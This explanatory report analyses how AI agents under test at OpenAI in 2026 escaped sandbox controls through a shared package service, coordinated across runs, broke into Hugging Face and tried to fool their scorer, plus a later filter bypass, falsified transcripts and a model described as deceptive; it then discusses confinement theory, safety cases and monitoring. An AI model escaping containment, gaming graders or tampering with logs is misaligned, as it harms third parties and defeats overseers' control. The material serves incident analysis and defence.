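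## OpenAI's test environment and the Hugging Face incident

Two separately run gates protect little if both rely on a third system that an attacker can take over. OpenAI's test environment relied on such a system. In July 2026, AI agents under test there got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to do this; they were working on ExploitGym, a test in which an agent has to exploit a given software flaw. On 26 August, OpenAI published a technical report on the incident and the risks it had built the controls to address.

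### The risks on OpenAI's list

OpenAI says the controls were "intended to address" three risks: unauthorised or uncontrolled outgoing network traffic, contact with prohibited destinations, and too little visibility into what a model did on the network. A gate can block traffic and destinations, but visibility depends on monitoring that records what happened and which agent did it.

OpenAI wrote this summary after the incident, so it is weak evidence of how precise the list was beforehand. The summary names events but does not specify an attacker or any conditions under which the controls would hold.

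Removing the network connection is the surest way to stop outgoing traffic, but OpenAI did not do this everywhere because it wanted agents to have a usable computer, with a command line, a browser and a way to install software packages. Some tasks ran without internet access, while others needed limited browsing or particular packages. OpenAI ran an internal service that fetched packages from the public internet so that agents would not contact public sites themselves. It describes this setup as a balance between security and usefulness, based on its understanding of the threat at the time.

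OpenAI's products include classifiers that block high-risk cyber activity. The company switched these off for ExploitGym because blocking attacks would hide what a model could do. This is a sound way to measure ability, but it made containment depend more on the test environment's isolation.

### From May to July

The table follows OpenAI's account.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people did |
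|---|---|---|
| May | In training runs, agents that lacked files for their tasks began leaving requests for other agents. By 26 May, some had reached the internet without permission | Late in the month, an internal team at OpenAI noticed both kinds of activity |
| 26–27 June | Agents gained administrator rights over the package service | A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym, and on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
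| 4–7 July | Heavy use by agents made the service fail | Responders found the takeover, rebuilt the service and closed the flaw. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July |
| 8–10 July | Agents reached the internet again and set up a new message board | OpenAI had not yet detected this |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems | OpenAI did not know |
| 16–17 July | | Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion, and OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected |
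| 19–21 July | Agents took over part of OpenAI's research systems | An alert on 19 July started an investigation. OpenAI found the link to Hugging Face the next day and disclosed it on 21 July |

The agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers, obtained production passwords and keys, and downloaded four private code repositories. An internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol, now a product, did less.

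METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. They had already found a way to produce the answers, but expected the scorer to check how they had got them. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack could not have improved the agents' scores.

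Three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI for this investigation. They mainly studied the week from 7 to 13 July and did not check OpenAI's own report. The account of what happened in May and June, including the missed warnings, therefore comes from OpenAI.

### The assumptions behind the list

Outbound access was already on the list of threats, so adding "an agent reaches the internet" would have changed nothing. The agents still did what the controls should have prevented. Those controls could work only under certain conditions, at least three of which did not hold.

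OpenAI says it had tested and validated the sandbox, but the agents combined several previously unknown flaws in the package service. Testers can remove only the flaws they find, so a clean test result reveals little about what a model can do if it is better than they are at finding flaws.

OpenAI had reason to expect such skill. Before the incident, it wrote in *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* that it was planning as though each new model could reach its "High" level of cyber capability, at which a model may be able to develop working attacks on unknown flaws. In OpenAI's defence, planning for such a model is different from knowing that one is already running, and ExploitGym was meant to measure what the model could do. But a test of how well a model attacks software has to run in an environment that could contain a model with the highest possible score, because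 nobody knows the score until the test is over.

OpenAI was also relying on test runs staying separate. Each run had its own isolated environment, but many runs used the same package service. According to METR, that service was not designed to keep its users' activity apart or to stop them from communicating with each other.

Separation matters because it determines whether agents can pool what they find. Suppose an escape requires *k* different flaws, and each of *n* agents has a chance *p* of finding any one of them. If the discoveries are independent, the chance that somebody has a complete route is

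1 − (1 − pᵏ)ⁿ when the agents work alone, and (1 − (1 − p)ⁿ)ᵏ when they share everything.

With 1,000 agents, three flaws and a 1% chance that any given agent finds a given flaw, the first formula gives about 0.1% and the second more than 99.9%. These numbers are invented, but they show how a barrier could be adequate against a thousand agents working separately and almost useless if they communicate.

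The remaining condition for the barrier to hold was that the package service did nothing for the agents except supply packages, because the service had the internet access that they lacked.

This last failure may not belong among the assumptions. OpenAI used the service partly to keep agents away from the public internet, so one could count it as part of the gate. In that case, the gate failed against a listed attack and the claim made for it was false. If the gate only relied on the service, the claim was conditional and the condition did not hold. Without a written list of assumptions from before July, outsiders can't tell which description is right, and OpenAI could choose either one afterwards. The separation of runs is a clearer case of a false assumption, although one could also call it a gap in the list of attacks, since OpenAI's summary does not mention communication between agents.

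*From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (2026) objects that the common description of the incident, "escaped virtual containment", treats several distinct boundary failures as one, and that saying the agents "acted independently" hides the role of shared infrastructure and repeated runs. The paper also describes a contrasting case at Anthropic, whose models reached real systems during tests without having to find any unknown flaw. The instructions described an offline simulation, but the test environment had a live connection. Because the false assumption was about configuration, even a weak model could have crossed the boundary.

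### One entry, written beforehand

The table uses the six-part form for threat-list entries introduced earlier. The middle column is a reconstruction of what a careful team might have written before July, not OpenAI's text.

| Field | Possible entry before July | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | One model under test, trying to solve its task within one run, using known techniques | About 1,200 agents shared discoveries, including flaws that nobody had known about |
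| Path | A connection from the sandbox to the internet, either direct or through a supporting service | Agents got out through a supporting service |
| Boundary | The line between the test environment and the internet | Agents also crossed the lines between runs and entered OpenAI's research systems |
| Target | The network restrictions | The package service that the restrictions depended on |
| Harm | Invalid test results, because the model looked up answers | An intrusion into another company |
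| Control, evidence and residual risk | No direct connection; sandbox tests passed; occasional contact with a prohibited site | Unknown flaws defeated the control, and the harm was far greater than the stated residual risk |

This entry could easily have passed a review because it names the right event, a plausible path, and a control with test results behind it. Most of the error is in two words in the attacker field, "one" and "known". A reviewer who questioned them would have had to ask whether the package service could withstand a skilled attacker and whether one agent could use it to reach another.

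The harm field also matters, because a team that expected only spoiled test results would have had little reason to strengthen isolation or stop a test early.

### Lampson's confinement problem

Computer scientists have known for decades that programs can communicate through resources they share. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes a customer who runs someone else's program on private data and wants to be sure that the program does not pass the data on. A reference monitor that blocks access to every forbidden file does not solve this problem, because the program can leak data through actions it is allowed to take.

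Lampson sorted the leaks he could think of into three groups. A program can leave data in storage that another program reads later. It can hide data in a legitimate output, such as the bill for its services. It can also use what Lampson called a covert channel, something nobody intended for communication, such as how busy it keeps the computer.

Total isolation, in which a confined program never calls another program, would prevent all of this, but Lampson considered it impractical. He proposed instead that any program a confined program calls must either be confined too or be trusted by the customer not to leak data or help others leak it. OpenAI's package service could reach the internet, so it was not confined. Under Lampson's rule it therefore had to be trustworthy, but it was not trustworthy against these agents.

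Lampson also required a confined program to have no memory from one call to the next. OpenAI's agents had something close to a shared memory, because one run could leave material in the service for another to find. OpenAI reports that on 19 July, agents in a separate test used material left by earlier agents to regain administrator rights.

"A Note on the Confinement Problem" would not have led a reader to expect the attack on Hugging Face, because Lampson was concerned with programs that leak data and did not consider one that breaks into other companies. He did name the weakness that let the agents work together, and he warned that there was unlikely to be a rigorous way to find every channel in a system of even moderate complexity.

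In a 1975 reply to Lampson, summarised in lecture slides from Purdue University, Steven Lipner concluded that designers could close storage and legitimate channels with little loss of efficiency, but that closing covert channels might be impossible where programs share physical resources. The agents' message board was a form of shared storage, so OpenAI could probably have prevented it without much loss of efficiency if it had treated messages between runs as a threat.

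### Missed warnings

A critic could accept all this and still say that the main failure was in OpenAI's response. If OpenAI had stopped the tests on 27 June and kept them stopped until it understood what the agents were doing, the intrusion two weeks later would not have happened, whatever was on the threat list. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* presents the missed warnings as the main finding of the technical report. OpenAI wrote in the report that some early signals "could have" led to an earlier response, but in its summary, published the same day, it wrote that they "should have".

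The people who respond to alerts also need a threat model. On 27 June, the on-call staff saw attack-like behaviour from a test that asks agents to attack software, so they may have thought the test was working normally. A threat model entry saying that separate runs must not communicate, with an instruction to stop the test if they did, would have given the staff a reason to act.

The repair in early July had a similar weakness. Responders took the takeover seriously, but they fixed only the flaw that the agents had used. OpenAI still assumed that the package service was sound and left it in place when the tests restarted. On 8 July, the agents got back onto the internet through a different flaw.

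A better list would not have fixed everything. An internal team had seen the message board in late May, and the responders of 27 June saw it too, but the information was not passed on in a way that made its importance apparent to the leaders who handled the July outage. OpenAI also already had software that checked models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but did not run it on these tests. OpenAI says the current version of that software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, though it is easier to recognise an incident after studying it for weeks.

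SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*, a Vietnamese newspaper report citing NBC News, describes a civil suit in which California alleges that OpenAI ignored warning signs and knowingly tested risky models in an unsafe environment, creating foreseeable threats. California also alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had made only 27 of them public. If these allegations are correct, it becomes harder to argue that OpenAI could not have known its assumptions were weak.

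### Unsolved tasks and training

Another view is that OpenAI had trained its models to behave this way. OpenAI says in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first saw the incident mainly as a security issue and later understood that models had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks.

ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had solved. Some of those 198 may be impossible. They made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that some model had solved, since (0.93 / 198) ÷ (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47. Agents that had more room to reason also used the board more often. Difficulty and persistence probably combined to increase use of the board, because an agent with an impossible task never reaches a solution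 that would let it stop.

Training had made such behaviour more likely. OpenAI found that models had sometimes received rewards after probing parts of the system they were not supposed to touch, and the probing became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model. The scoring of the July test may have added to the problem. Brad Knox, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, and two co-authors found that an agent got the same failing mark whether it admitted defeat or was caught cheating, according to Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face*. If success earns 1 point and both kinds of failure earn 0, cheating has a higher expected score than admitting defeat whenever it has any chance of working. If being caught lost the agent 4 points, cheating would have the higher expected score only if the chance of getting away with it were above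 80%. A test score does not train the model, so the scoring explains the behaviour only if earlier training had taught the agents to pursue scores.

In *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a newsletter on AI, criticises OpenAI for treating the problem as mostly mundane. Mowshowitz has a point that better network rules don't change what a model tries to do, though instructions can to some extent. In OpenAI's later experiments, running models with ChatGPT's software and standing instructions could make them more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. Even a hundredfold reduction among the 700 agents that joined the attack would have left about seven taking part. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI has not published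 the instructions it gave the agents in July, so outsiders can't tell how clearly it had described the limits.

So many agents attacked because of their training, and they had so long to do it because staff responded slowly. The barrier should have held anyway, because a control architecture is meant to work when training fails. The slow response is the stronger of the two rival explanations, since stopping the tests in June would have been enough by itself. But staff would have had to recognise the danger in time, and the assumptions about skill and separation made that harder.

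### What OpenAI now assumes

In its report, OpenAI tells other organisations to stop assuming that sophisticated attacks need continuous human direction, proceed one step at a time, or are limited by human attention and coordination. Defenders should expect agents to continue across tasks, share discoveries and combine weaknesses that look harmless on their own. They should also expect attacks on the controls themselves. On 19 July, agents read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's systems, including credentials for the sensors of its security monitoring tool.

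OpenAI is therefore designing its research systems on the assumption that an attacker may already control any single test run, service or machine. In the gate's claim, a compromise of the package service, which the assumptions S had ruled out, becomes one of the attacks A that the architecture has to stop. The new claim is stronger and harder to meet. It still depends on the remaining layers not sharing a weakness, so OpenAI wants its controls to be independent and plans to have its own models test them continuously.

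*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) recreated the agents' coordination in an offline test. It recommends keeping shared services out of the sandbox, because a rule against using them failed. The test could not reproduce the escape, so it supports this recommendation better than it supports any conclusion about how strong the outer barrier must be.

### The August safeguards

OpenAI announced many of the practical changes on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The company told reporters that the changes were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). It had also found that Astra, an upcoming model not involved in the incident, might reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability in the company's safety framework.

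OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that uses rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It now requires stronger isolation wherever model-written code runs, and it has removed shared services that might be vulnerable. It designed the new network controls so that one compromised run or service cannot by itself reach the internet or other internal networks.

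The new monitoring uses small detectors to inspect a model's internal activity at every token and pass possible problems to larger automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and reasoning. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the system flags a concern. If the concern is a likely breach of a critical boundary, the alert goes to safety, security and research staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless they establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. By contrast, the test was allowed to continue on 27 June because nobody saw a need to stop it.

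If both steps take the full time, an hour passes between the first sign of trouble and the pause. In July, the agents exchanged an average of about 550 messages and files an hour, and on 11 July they shared the first credentials from Hugging Face's production systems within 30 minutes of obtaining them. Monitoring could therefore easily be too late to stop the attack itself, so it has to catch the preparations, which took days. OpenAI is working on a way to end tests automatically if staff do not respond.

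Monitoring also depends on accurate records. About 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained small falsifications by the agents, which had found a way to make one command look like another. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. The two findings may concern different records, but together they are a good reason to add evidence tampering to the threat list.

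OpenAI estimates that monitoring requires additional computing power equal to roughly 20% of that used to run the monitored models. With a fixed compute budget, that would reduce the amount of monitored work by about 17%, since 1 / 1.2 ≈ 0.83. The overhead varies widely between tasks, and OpenAI gives no false-alarm rate, so it is unclear how often the new rule interrupts harmless research. OpenAI has shifted the balance between security and usefulness since the spring, when it accepted the risk of a shared package service to give its agents a more useful computer.

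## OpenAI's safety cases for training runs

By September 2026, OpenAI was also writing safety cases for its training runs, which required staff to explain why a run was safe. Britain introduced the first formal safety cases in 1965 for its nuclear industry, and engineers now also write them for aircraft, cars and medical systems (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026).

### Claim, argument and evidence

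A safety case consists of a claim the developer wants reviewers to accept, evidence such as test results, and an argument for why the evidence supports the claim. If a red team makes 300 attempts to get an agent out of a sandbox and all of them fail, those failures are evidence. To conclude that no agent can get out, the developer also needs an argument that the 300 attempts cover everything an agent might try. Feakins and colleagues found a published framework for AI that lacks this step. In it, the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack rests directly on evidence.

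Here is a short containment argument for an invented training run:

**Claim: no agent in this run can reach the live internet**

- Argument: an agent can get out only through a service it can contact, so engineers can list those services and close every way out
  - Claim 1: the list contains every service an agent can contact
    - Evidence: an inventory based on the network's settings, and a search by testers who had not seen the inventory
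  - Claim 2: no listed service gives a single agent a way out
    - Evidence: attacks on each service by the most capable model available
  - Claim 3: agents in separate runs cannot help one another
    - Evidence: failed attempts to pass messages between runs
- Assumptions: the model in training is no better at attacking than the model in the tests, and nobody changes a service without repeating the tests

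Claims 2 and 3 rely on the attacks in the threat list, while claim 1 is about whether that list is complete. Testing ten thousand more attacks on the listed services would strengthen claim 2 but not claim 1. If the team is 80% sure that the list is complete, and any missing service would offer a way out, the team's confidence in the main claim can't exceed 80%, however well the tests go. The Windows 2000 trace from threats to defences had the same limit.

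*Safety Cases* (2024), an early framework for AI by Clymer and others, has developers first specify the outcomes they consider unacceptable and then justify their assumptions about the setting, for example that the weights are secure from human attackers. They then examine how the AI system could cause a catastrophe.

### The September 20 incident

On 20 September, about a month after OpenAI announced its August safeguards, an agent in a training run was trying to identify the author of a blog post from clues. It was supposed to access only a stored copy of the web. When its searches failed, it found a gap in a network filter and used it to query a public chatbot. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) quotes OpenAI's report on the incident: "Our safety case assumed that the model could not access the live internet". OpenAI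 had also assumed that its monitoring would detect any successful attempt to do so.

After the July incident, outsiders couldn't tell whether a gate had failed or an assumption had been false. This time OpenAI had stated its assumptions and could identify the ones that failed, which is an improvement. But the first assumption covers nearly everything that containment has to achieve. In the outline above, it is the main claim, supported by three further claims and their evidence. If a safety case assumes this claim, reviewers have no reason to ask whether the list of services is complete. OpenAI may have argued for it in another document, in which case that argument was wrong.

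The second assumption held only in part. According to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*, the monitoring system detected the incident about 15 minutes after the agent reached the chatbot, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. The run should then have stopped automatically but didn't, and staff were unsure whether it was meant to stop. They stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after the reviewer acknowledged the alert. OpenAI's August procedure for likely breaches of a critical boundary allowed 30 minutes.

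OpenAI then found earlier cases in which agents had reached outside services by a similar route, and the system had underrated the severity of some of them. Reviewers had sometimes concluded that an attempt had failed because the agent didn't get the information it wanted, even though its requests had left the sandbox. A more precise entry in the threat list could have prevented this mistake by making clear to a hurried reviewer whether "the agent reaches the internet" means that it sends a request or that it receives a useful answer.

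The earlier cases suggest that the August list didn't last a full month, because the safety case was wrong for some time before anyone noticed. The type of attack wasn't new, since agents had also got out through a supporting service in July. An entry such as "an agent gets out through a supporting service" would have been correct in both months and may stay correct for years, but the inventory of services and their settings can become outdated whenever an engineer changes a setting or a more capable model starts training.

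### What the pause added to the list

OpenAI stopped the affected run and then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It decided never to resume training that model, although the reward signal had correctly penalised the behaviour. It also added two independent blocks, either of which would have prevented this incident.

During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents attack its research systems. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the agents found unknown software flaws and badly configured services that let them leave sandboxes, move between systems, reach the live internet and communicate with agents they were supposed to be isolated from. OpenAI repaired these weaknesses and resumed training on 1 October. Finding so many in 11 days is good evidence that the earlier inventory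 was far from complete, and some routes are probably still missing.

One of the flaws was in Brotli, a widely used program for compressing data. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that Brotli's developers had fixed the underlying bug in February, before anyone knew it affected security, but had not released a new version. A company that installed every official release and checked every public list of vulnerabilities would still have had the flaw.

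The Tribune also reports that OpenAI concluded from the exercise only that the teams had found no easy way for the agents to get online undetected by monitoring. This does not rule out routes that take effort to exploit or routes that the monitors would detect. Detectable routes are tolerable only if someone stops the run in time.

### The September guidelines

On 28 September, during the pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model (one of the most capable). The guidelines cover alignment training, containment, monitoring and who approves a run. The table draws on The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* and the Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*.

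| Guideline | Effect on the threat list |
|---|---|
| Clean up training tasks and penalise models that exploit them | Makes attacks less likely; the exploits that reviewers find can become new entries |
| Track whether models recognise tests, and set limits that block progress | Tests whether the other evidence is reliable |
| Attack the sandbox and surrounding systems with versions of the model still in training | Tests existing entries and can add new ones |
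| Attack every service the model could touch, including the stored copy of the web | Adds entries, because the team first has to find every service |
| Keep agents' transcripts in storage that nobody can edit | Protects the evidence against tampering |
| Monitor runs live, missing as few misaligned actions as possible | Tests existing entries during real use and can reveal new ones |
| Pause a run automatically if nobody acknowledges an urgent alert in time | Changes nothing on the list, but limits the harm |
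| Give several senior reviewers a veto | Adds entries only if a reviewer notices a gap |

The guideline on services gives the most support to claim 1 in the outline, because a team told to attack every service within reach must first list them, which a team told only to attack "the sandbox" could skip. Testing with a version of the model still in training also helps with the assumption about skill, because the tester improves along with the attacker. OpenAI wants a safety analysis before anyone uses a model this way, since the test itself could go wrong.

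OpenAI also recommends that automatic graders not see a model's step-by-step reasoning. If graders scored this reasoning, training could teach the model to write reasoning that looks harmless, which would make the monitors that read it less useful. Another guideline is that the developer should be able to find everywhere it used a model's output, for example to generate training data or grade other models, and remove the effects if the model turns out to be misaligned.

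A monitor that misses very few dangerous actions tends to produce false alarms. Suppose, hypothetically, that agents take a million actions a day, ten of them are dangerous, and the monitor flags all ten plus 0.1% of the rest. Staff receive about 1,000 false alarms for ten real ones. At a ratio like that, people will sometimes dismiss a real alert, as OpenAI's reviewers did before September.

### Dissent and invalidation

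The reviewers with a veto could include the head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Any one of them can stop a run, so a single worried reviewer doesn't have to persuade the others. But they all read the same document, written by someone who probably wants the run to go ahead. If the author left out an attack, having three reviewers may add little protection over having one.

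A written dissent by someone other than the safety case's author can help by describing the most likely way for the case to be wrong. The author then has to add an entry, produce evidence or declare the attack out of scope. Clymer and others proposed a similar "risk case" for reviewers to read alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that the British Ministry of Defence considered and rejected risk cases, and that the inventors of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases. This is a reasonable objection to borrowing the name and format, but a weaker one to having an opponent read the argument.

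The author can also state in advance which findings would invalidate the case. For the invented run, these could be an unlisted service, any message between separate runs, or a new model that does much better in tests of attacking software. Any of these findings would stop training until someone had repaired the argument. The pause should extend to every run that depends on the same assumption, as OpenAI's did in September. One repair may be enough if a listed attack succeeds, but a successful unlisted attack also casts doubt on how the team made the list.

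Such a rule works only if people report what they find. OpenAI recommends that the senior managers in charge of a run be accountable for its safety case and for the response to any incident, and that this count in their performance reviews. This gives them a reason to write a careful case, but it could also discourage them from reporting a finding that would stop their own run, so someone outside the team should be able to report it too.

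### The November layers

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) extends the approach from training to release. OpenAI organises its protections in four layers and relies to different degrees on sandboxing, monitoring, the model's alignment and system-level controls (limits in the software around the model). A model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage.

| Stage | What the model can reach | Main protections |
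|---|---|---|
| Research | Isolated environments without live internet access | Sandboxing and monitoring |
| Internal deployment, in which staff use the model for their work | More of the internet, staff messages, code and internal systems | Alignment, system-level controls and live monitoring |
| External deployment | Customers' data and, in some products, their computers | Alignment and system-level controls, with monitoring in most settings |

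In the research stage, OpenAI treats the model as an untrusted component, much as the invoice company treats its agent. Teams of its strongest models continuously try to reach the live internet, escape security boundaries or communicate with agents they are supposed to be isolated from. The last goal is an addition, since OpenAI's summary of the risks its controls addressed before July does not include it.

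OpenAI relies more on the model behaving well once employees start using it. A model that can read staff messages and change code can do a lot of damage through permitted actions, and a sandbox strict enough to prevent this would make the model useless. "The model is aligned" therefore becomes one of the assumptions S in the gate's claim, and the evidence for it has to come from the research stage. This is a weaker argument than a control architecture aims for, though the remaining controls and monitoring still limit what a misaligned model can do.

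OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra is some evidence that the company takes this assumption seriously. Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems as saying that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had done and would go ahead with tasks without asking permission.

OpenAI has also built a "Control Room" that it says can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction. The stop works in the systems that run the models, so it no longer depends on each experiment having its own working switch. This fixes the mechanical failure of 20 September, but it doesn't help with the confusion over whether to stop the run, because the 35 seconds begin only when someone gives the order.

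Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes a test of the new monitoring on recorded activity from July. The system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox, more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. The test covers an attack already listed in the threat model, and it doesn't show how the monitoring would perform against live agents, which might try to hide from it in ways the recorded ones couldn't.

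### Established practice and its limits

Feakins and colleagues argue that most work on safety cases for frontier AI borrows the name from older industries and leaves out much of the method. In those industries, engineers start a safety case when development begins and maintain it until they retire the system. AI researchers have mostly written about the decision to deploy, and their cases tend to conclude that a model is safe because tests found nothing wrong. The safety case for an aircraft engine includes tests but also relies on design decisions made throughout development. Without a history of such decisions, a safety case can become what the field calls "paper safety", a document that only serves to approve a decision already made.

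OpenAI's guidelines address part of this criticism because they apply before and during training. But they cover only reinforcement learning, not the earlier training that gives a model most of its knowledge. Feakins and colleagues also object to separate safety cases for separate stages, since decisions at one stage affect the others. For example, a training method that makes a model's reasoning harder to read weakens the monitoring that employees and customers rely on later.

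*Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* (Long, 2026) explains that safety engineers draw a boundary around the system, specify its operating conditions, and usually consider harm from its intended use but not from deliberate attacks. Feakins and colleagues, who are also at York with Long, note that safety cases and security cases have historically been separate fields. A developer that copied an aviation safety case could therefore analyze accidents very well without ever listing threats.

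Drawing the boundary is also harder for AI. Long warns that if engineers draw it too narrowly, nobody deals with some of the risks they are responsible for, and if they draw it too widely, they have to answer for things they can't control. In July, OpenAI's package service was wrongly left outside such a boundary, or at least nobody had examined it as part of the containment system.

Ryan Greenblatt has a more basic objection, which Feakins and colleagues summarise. He thinks safety cases make people reason worse, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Someone whose job is to show that a run is safe will tend to look for supporting evidence. The reply from York is that a proper safety case collects evidence about risks throughout development. That is persuasive when the safety case's author would abandon the run if the evidence were bad. The September pause is one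 of the few public signs of how OpenAI behaves in that situation.

OpenAI calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" and says that it is hard to make them as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power, because new levels of capability bring new and complex behaviour. Yet it already used the term for the document behind the September run, so an OpenAI safety case may not resemble one for a reactor.

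David Robinson, who oversaw safety reports for 12 of OpenAI's model launches before resigning, thinks the company should work to that standard now. In The Business Times' *‘Time for trial and error is over’*, he criticises OpenAI's habit of releasing systems and then strengthening the safeguards when problems appear. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to. Mowshowitz wrote that the guidelines would be "miles ahead of where we are today" if OpenAI fully implemented them, but he wasn't sure they would be enough.

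### What outsiders can verify

Most of the evidence about these safety cases comes from OpenAI. In September, it began publishing regular reports on misaligned behaviour, starting with six. The Standard's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* (2026) notes that OpenAI doesn't consider the reports complete or a guide to how often such behaviour occurs. It also notes that OpenAI had acknowledged some earlier incidents only after others reported them. Outsiders can use the reports to add attacks to their own lists, but not to estimate how many attacks are missing from OpenAI's list.

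In a pilot review of OpenAI's safeguards earlier in 2026, METR and Redwood Research found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them that it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes by late October.

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, whose work is meant to complement its safety cases. Mowshowitz sets out the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. They will assess whether training rewarded subversion (covertly working against the developer), whether strong tests bring it out, whether models have attempted it during internal use, and whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.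 These questions don't cover whether the sandbox can contain the model, although OpenAI relies heavily on sandboxing during training.

OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence, from its reports, but it cannot do so merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can verify it independently. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September.

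### Shared standards

Other AI companies have the same difficulty as the public. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, OpenAI complains that it makes important safety decisions without knowing whether its competitors follow comparable standards, and that its September pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage. It proposes that developers demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. For the first threshold, the main criterion would be whether people can reliably monitor the model. The proposal builds on a 22 November essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

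OpenAI wants to base the thresholds on perplexity, alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives probability *pᵢ* to the token that actually comes next at position *i*, its perplexity over *N* tokens is

exp(−(1/N) Σ ln *pᵢ*).

A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1/8 would have a perplexity of 8, and a better model would have a lower one. OpenAI has published how its models' perplexity has changed over time.

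A developer could use a shared measure of this kind to decide when to review its threat list. If a company tested its containment against a model with a perplexity of 8 and the next one reaches 6, the company needs new evidence for its assumption about the attacker's skill. But perplexity can miss changes that matter for containment. In July, the agents became far more dangerous by sharing discoveries, which wouldn't have changed any single model's ability to predict text. Better tools could also make agents more dangerous without changing perplexity. The results also depend on the test text and on how each company divides it into tokens, so competitors would have to agree on both.

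Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027. It could settle such details and require members to share new kinds of attack, so that when one company discovers an attack during a pause, the others can add it to their lists before their own agents find it.
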